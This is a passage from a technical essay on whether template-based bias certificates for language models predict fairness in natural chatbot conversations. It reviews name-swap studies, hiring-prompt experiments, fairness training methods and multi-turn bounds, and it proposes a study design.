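The baseline can also remove some of the detector's errors. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) reports that typos and informal spelling in responses can shift the bias that a model judge measures. If both comparisons contain similar surface noise, much of this effect should cancel. Errors that the identity term triggers would remain, because they appear only in the swap comparison.

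### When the cause matters less

If a model consistently writes worse references for women, this harms them whether the cause is a stereotype or awkward phrasing, such as a sentence where "female" is a less common word. The flagged rate includes this harm, which is a good reason to publish the ordinary bound alongside the excess over the baseline, rather than the excess alone.

The reply works best when the differences mostly favour one group. If they go equally often in each direction, men and women fare the same on average, and the problem is that the model's answers are arbitrary. That can still be dangerous, because a model that changes 14% of its diagnoses when someone rewords a sentence puts every patient at risk. But calling the problem gender bias could lead the developer to the wrong remedy.

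Demir and colleagues train models to respond alike to matched demographic prompts, which reduces the disparity even if its cause is unknown. Their training code swaps only a fixed list of gender and race words in the sampled responses and doesn't change names or indirect cues. A developer whose model behaves like Model A would probably need to train on ordinary paraphrases too, then repeat both comparisons.

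## Testing whether a certificate predicts fairness in natural conversations

Few people send a chatbot anything that looks like a template. They might paste in half a cover letter, ask three things at once, and give their name at the end or not at all. Transfer is the degree to which a result on templates predicts how a model behaves in conversations like these. A certificate doesn't guarantee transfer, and the little evidence so far is mostly discouraging.

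### How far the guarantee stretches

Suppose that a tester has certified a model on the prompt distribution Δ. A company wants to know the unbiased rate on N, the prompts its users actually send, each paired with a copy that signals another group. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

TV(Δ, N) = ½ Σₓ |Δ(x) − N(x)|,

where Δ(x) and N(x) are the probabilities of drawing the prompt set x. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no prompt set can come from both.

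The two unbiased rates can differ by at most this distance, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn Δ into N. It moves from prompt sets that are more common in the templates to prompt sets that are more common in real use. In the worst case, the model is always unbiased on the sets that lose probability and always biased on the sets that gain it, so the unbiased rate falls by the whole amount moved.

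A lower bound of 0.93 therefore drops to 0.73 at a distance of 0.2, and at a distance of 1 no guarantee remains. A company can get a slightly higher bound if it knows how the distributions overlap. If 80% of its prompts came from exactly the certified distribution and the rest from anywhere, the bound would be 0.8 × 0.93 ≈ 0.74.

In practice the distance is close to 1. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) mixed 18,900 prompts from DiscrimEval, the dataset of yes-or-no decisions, with 18,900 random English messages to ChatGPT. They converted each prompt into a list of 1,536 numbers representing its meaning, then used a standard algorithm to sort the lists into two clusters without information about their source. In each of ten runs, the clusters matched the two sources for at least 99.7% of the prompts.

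The paper doesn't calculate the distance, but that figure gives a rough estimate. If someone can guess the source of prompts in an even mix with accuracy a, the distance must be at least 2a − 1, which here is 0.994. Subtracting 0.994 from 0.93 gives a negative number, so no guarantee remains. DiscrimEval consists of fairly natural paragraphs, whereas many prompts in LLMCert-B begin with 100 random tokens.

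Total variation treats two prompts that differ by a comma as entirely different, so the distance between almost any set of templates and almost any log of conversations is near 1, even if the model behaves the same way in both. A more useful bound would have to assume that similar prompts have similar unbiased rates, and the rewording experiments give some reason to doubt that. So we need experiments to find out whether template results transfer to natural conversations.

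### Short tests against longer tasks

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) compares an abstract test of gender bias with three tasks that people might ask a model to do. The abstract test gives the model a fragment such as "accountant is" and adds up the probabilities that the next word is one of eleven male words, such as "he", then does the same for eleven female words. The longer tasks are writing a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be an accountant, a persona of the kind product designers use to imagine customers, and a paragraph for someone learning English.

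They used 40 occupations, half of them mostly male and half mostly female, and generated 30 or 64 texts for each occupation and task. A text counted as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male. They then scored every model on three measures:

- **Neutrality** is the average size of the difference between the male and female shares, whichever is larger.
- **Skew** is the average of the male share minus the female share.
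- **Stereotype** is the average share of texts that match the occupation's usual gender, minus the share that don't.

The longer tasks covered nine models, but the abstract test covered only seven because it needs next-word probabilities, which the providers of GPT-4 and Mixtral didn't supply. The table gives the rank correlations between the abstract test and each longer task. A correlation of 1 means that the test and the task rank the seven models in the same order, and −1 means that they rank them in opposite orders.

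| Longer task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. A buyer choosing among the three sizes of Llama 2 would have picked the 13B model on all three abstract measures. That choice would have been right in three of the nine comparisons with longer tasks, the same as expected from guessing. In an earlier version of the paper, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) used a pronoun puzzle as the stereotype test ("The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients"), and the same choice was right in two of nine.

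A buyer choosing among all seven models would have been wrong in all nine comparisons. Random picks would also be wrong in all nine about a quarter of the time, if the comparisons were independent.

Results on one longer task didn't predict results on another either, with average correlations of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.18. Writing more realistic templates may therefore not fix certificates, because a certificate for bedtime stories might not predict bias in personas.

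I would put much less weight on these results than the paper's conclusion does, though not because of anything careless in the tests.

With seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.5, the test would detect it only about 15% of the time, and an observed value of 0.12 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly −0.7 to 0.8. The seven models also come from just two families, Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM.

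The study also scored skew and stereotype oddly. It counted the lowest score as the least biased even when that score was negative, so a model that wrote only about women would have ranked as the least biased on skew. No prompt named a gender, since the models supplied it themselves, so the study bears on certificates only by analogy. It gives good reason not to assume that certificates predict fairness in natural conversations, but only weak evidence that they don't.

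### Realistic detail in hiring prompts

Hiring allows a closer comparison, because the task can stay the same while the prompt becomes more realistic. Simple instructions not to discriminate can remove bias in plain hiring prompts. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to be selective, such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates. Bias then appeared despite the anti-discrimination instructions, with interview rates differing by up to 12% in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men.

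A certificate based on the plain prompts could have passed these models, and a change of task can't explain the failure. A high acceptance rate may be part of the explanation. If a model invites 98% of all candidates to interview, the gap between two groups can't be large, however biased the model is. Instructing the model to be selective makes a larger gap possible. A tester who certifies a hiring tool should therefore match the employer's real acceptance rate as well as its wording.

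### Real messages with swapped names

ChatGPT may have a user's name because its Memory feature stored it or because the user entered it in a profile called Custom Instructions. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI used these features to swap identities without changing the message. They took 1.1 million opening messages from ChatGPT subscribers, sorted into 66 tasks such as debugging code and writing cover letters. They generated responses for users with different names, such as Ashley and Anthony, and tested six models.

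GPT-4o acted as the rater. It saw the message and both responses but not the names. It had to decide whether giving one response to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype and, if so, which response would go to whom. It rated each pair twice, with the responses in both orders. The score for a prompt x is

h(x) = Pr(the pair fits the stereotype) − Pr(the pair reverses it),

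and the reported rate is the average of h(x) over the prompts. The subtraction removes the chance mismatches that inflate LLMCert-B's agreement rule.

On a random sample of messages, the gender score was below 0.1% for every model. Scores were highest for stories, where GPT-3.5 Turbo scored above 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. In GPT-4o mini's responses to 100,000 random messages, the rater found no significant difference by gender or race in accuracy, clarity or other aspects of quality.

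To check the rater, Eloundou and colleagues had 40 people judge each of about 50 pairs per comparison. The rater's scores correlated with the average human score at 0.86 for gender, 0.75 for Asian and white names, 0.67 for Black and white names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. The gender results are therefore more reliable than the racial ones.

These are the best published figures on bias in ordinary chatbot use, but they cover a narrow kind of bias. The researchers used only the first message of each conversation, only in English, and removed the small fraction of prompts and responses that implied a gender or race. They acknowledge that groups also differ in how they write and what they ask about, which swapping names can't capture. At the time, ChatGPT had access to a name in only about 15% of a user's chats. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the main analysis because the messages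 are private. Even a small rate can affect many people, since 0.1% of 100 million responses is 100,000.

Across the study's 66 tasks, scores with names in Memory closely tracked scores with names in Custom Instructions (the paper gives the correlation as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another), but the Memory scores were about 2.15 times as high. A tester who used one feature to predict the other would rank the tasks almost perfectly and still get the rate wrong by a factor of about two. Because a certificate gives a rate, a high correlation with scores from natural conversations would not be enough to show that the rate holds there.

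OpenAI has kept using the method. Its system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report that accompanies the model, includes a first-person fairness evaluation. In the GPT-5.6 card, this is the only entry under bias evaluations, in a chapter that takes up less than a page.

### What template tests caught and missed during training

Demir and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tracked both template tests and open-ended answers while training a model. They started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had fine-tuned on conversations with no references to people. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several responses to a prompt and learns to prefer those that a reward model scores highly.

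They trained and tested on their labelled prompt pairs. Identity should make no difference to the answer in 1,737 of the 2,582 pairs and should change it in 379. Either is acceptable in the other 466. Most prompts came from public collections of requests to chatbots, but a language model had often inserted the identity, producing openings such as "I'm a white person. How do I achieve a long term savings goal?" The test therefore resembles real use more in its tasks and answers than in how people reveal who they are.

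Training for helpfulness alone made the model more useful and more biased. Judges scored its open-ended answers lower on all four of their criteria for equal treatment. Bias also increased on DiscrimEval, which uses templates and measures the gap between groups in the log odds of "yes". But on BBQ, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, the model scored as less biased than before the training.

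The reward model was partly responsible. When Demir and colleagues had it score identical responses under both prompts in a pair, it gave the higher score under the white prompt 69% of the time and under the male prompt 74%. A constant preference like this doesn't affect training, because training only compares responses to the same prompt. But the reward model also scored responses slightly higher under the prompt that had elicited them, which rewards the language model for tailoring its answers to each group.

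This seems to conflict with Eloundou and colleagues, who found that harmful gender stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times less common after reinforcement learning than before it. Much of the difference is probably because OpenAI's models began with plenty of bias to remove, while Demir and colleagues had deliberately built a model with very little. The training objectives and bias measures also differed.

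They tried four ways to reduce the bias. The simplest, response matching, penalises the model when its next-token probabilities differ between the two prompts. It did well on the forced-choice tests but trailed badly on open-ended answers. Asked about saving money, a model trained this way told the white user that race had no bearing on the matter. It told the Black user much the same, but also suggested Black-led financial institutions, nonprofits and churches.

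The most successful method compares answers written for both groups under the same prompt. If y is a response to prompt x, y′ is a response to its counterpart x′, r is the reward, and τ swaps the identity words in a response, training minimises

½ (E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½ (E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])².

Each bracket uses a single prompt, so any general preference for one of the prompts cancels out. This method gave the highest open-ended scores, although no method restored the low bias of the starting model. In a second experiment, the training data also included prompts where identity matters. The final DiscrimEval gap was the same with or without these corrections, but the judges preferred the corrected models' answers. A tester using only DiscrimEval would therefore have seen no benefit from the corrections.

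Demir and colleagues call forced-choice benchmarks "insufficient certifiers of invariance". Their evidence supports this only for one small model, two races and two genders. Response matching is the most worrying case for certificates because it shows how a developer can improve a model's test results far more than its answers. If vendors start training models to earn certificates, past evidence that test results carry over to natural conversations may no longer apply.

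### The case for keeping templates

Templates are still useful, and real messages have serious drawbacks. Only the company that runs a chatbot can sample its traffic, and privacy rules limit what it can publish. Traffic also contains few examples of some high-stakes requests. If one message in 10,000 asks for help choosing a tenant, a sample of 20,000 will include about two such requests, while a template can produce as many as the tester wants. An outsider can also rerun a published template to check the result, which is impossible with private logs.

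Templates are also useful for detecting changes between versions of a model. If an update lowers the unbiased rate on a template from 97% to 94%, a tester who takes 1,000 draws from each version, or 4,000 responses in total, would detect the drop about 90% of the time. The exact rate in real use matters less here, because a fall on the template usually signals a fall elsewhere, as it did when Demir and colleagues trained for helpfulness alone.

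The argument is much weaker when a buyer wants to choose between vendors or a regulator wants assurance before release. Both need a pass on the template to predict acceptable behaviour in use, and the hiring results show that a model can pass a plain test and fail a realistic one. A failed template test is at least a reason to investigate, but a pass may only mean that the template never created the conditions in which the bias appears.

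### Certifying real messages

A company with access to its own traffic can avoid much of the problem by making that traffic the prompt distribution. This combines the name swaps of Eloundou and colleagues with the intervals used in LLMCert-B:

1. Draw opening messages at random from recent conversations, using only those that users have allowed the company to analyse.
2. For each message, draw a name from each group's list and put it in the user's profile. Leave the message alone.
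3. Collect a response for each name, and have the rater judge the pair without seeing the names.
4. Count the pairs that fit a harmful stereotype and the pairs that reverse one.
5. Compute 95% bounds on the difference between the two rates, as with the paraphrase baseline.

Suppose that 20 of 20,000 pairs fit a stereotype and 2 reverse one. The difference between the two rates is 0.09 percentage points, with bounds of about 0.02 and 0.16. This estimate requires 40,000 responses from the tested model, and fifty draws would be far too few.

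Total variation is useful again here because one month's traffic resembles the next month's far more than a template does. If 2% of the probability moves to new kinds of message, the unbiased rate can fall by at most 2 percentage points. That is still large compared with a biased rate of 0.1%, so the company would need to repeat the test regularly.

OpenAI has already done this kind of sampling for GPT-5.5, estimating how often the model produces disallowed content on de-identified prompts that resemble its production traffic. Outsiders can use public collections of chatbot conversations, such as WildChat and LMSYS. Eloundou and colleagues mapped these collections and found that they overlapped considerably with private ChatGPT messages. They also published the system message that puts a name into Custom Instructions, so other researchers can reproduce that part of the set-up.

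Such a certificate still covers only the effect of a name on the first response. It would miss, for instance, a model that gives worse advice to people who write in dialect.

### Bounds over several turns

Identity often emerges gradually, for example when a user pastes in a signed letter on the fourth turn. No published bias certificate seems to cover identity revealed over several turns. For safety, *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a model stays safe throughout a conversation with an attacker.

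Let p be the lowest probability of staying safe on the next turn, across all the safe points the conversation can reach. The probability of staying safe for k turns is then at least pᵏ. With p = 0.95, this bound is 0.60 after 10 turns, 0.36 after 20 and 0.08 after 50.

A bias certificate's rate can't be used directly as p, because the rate is an average and p is a worst case. If each of ten turns has an average unbiased rate of 0.95, the probability that all ten are unbiased could be anywhere from 0.50, if no conversation has more than one failure, to 0.95, if the failures always occur together.

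Liu and colleagues try to improve on pᵏ with a property they call safety persistence. A model has it if, on each turn, it has at least probability β of staying safe and keeping most of its distance from unsafe territory. This gives a bound of βᵏ, which they say is better than pᵏ when β exceeds p. But as they define the two quantities, β can't exceed the true p, because staying safe with a margin is never more probable than staying safe. The new bound can help only if the available estimate of p is too low.

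The formal guarantee also covers only an attacker who makes small edits of about five characters to a set of reference messages. In tests on six models, conversations stayed safe more often than the bounds required, even under attacks that escalated gradually. This is reassuring about gradual attacks, but the guarantee doesn't cover them or the wider variety of ordinary conversation.

For bias, treating a whole conversation as one draw would be simpler. A second model could play the user, with instructions identical except for the identity, and the detector could compare the two finished conversations. One verdict per pair of conversations would give an ordinary Clopper-Pearson interval without multiplying anything. A certificate with 1,000 pairs of ten-turn conversations would take 20,000 responses.

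A tester comparing whole conversations must decide what to hold constant. Eloundou and colleagues used only opening messages, partly because a different first response might have changed what the user wrote next. A tester can fix all the user's messages in advance, which keeps the comparison controlled but makes the conversations stilted. If a simulated user reacts to each response instead, small early differences can grow, as they might in real conversations. The certificate then covers the combined behaviour of the tested model and the model simulating the user, so the tester should also run pairs of conversations with the same identity to see how much they diverge by chance.

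### A study that would settle the question

No study seems to have compared bias certificates with the same models' behaviour in natural conversations. Such a study would need about 30 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 between the two. The models should preferably come from at least ten developers, since models from one family tend to share faults.

Each model would get two certificates, one based on templates and one on sampled user messages, with the same groups, names and detector. People would have to check the detector on responses from both tests, because a detector that misses more bias in long answers could create a false difference between them. If the results diverged, testing real messages with short forced answers, or templates with long answers, could show whether the prompts or the response format caused the difference.

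The number of messages needed depends on how often the models produce biased pairs. Distinguishing a model with 0.1% biased pairs from one with 0.2% takes about 23,500 messages per model. On tasks with more bias, such as story writing, distinguishing 1% from 2% takes about 2,300. The researchers should sample these tasks more heavily, then reweight the results to match ordinary use.

Researchers should also run each test twice on separate samples, because a test with inconsistent results can't correlate strongly with another test. For example, suppose two runs of the template test have a correlation of 0.9, and two runs of the natural test have a correlation of only 0.5. Even if the underlying biases measured by the two tests were perfectly correlated, the test scores would have a correlation of only √(0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67. Without the repeat runs, researchers could mistake the effect of this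 noise for a failure of templates.

A correlation between template and natural rates would not be enough to justify relying on certificates. The study should also report how far each natural rate is from the template rate, and how often a model that meets a threshold on the template falls below it in natural conversations. It should then test whether adding the template score improves predictions based on a model's size and release date. Newer models might do better on both the template and natural conversations for unrelated reasons, in which case a buyer could choose the newest model without needing a certificate.

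The researchers should publish the templates, thresholds and analysis before collecting any responses. With 30 models, an observed correlation of 0.75 would mean the true correlation is probably between about 0.5 and 0.9, which is high enough to justify using templates to shortlist models. An observed correlation of 0.1 would rule out a true correlation above about 0.45, so vendors would have little basis for presenting a template certificate as evidence of fairness to their users.
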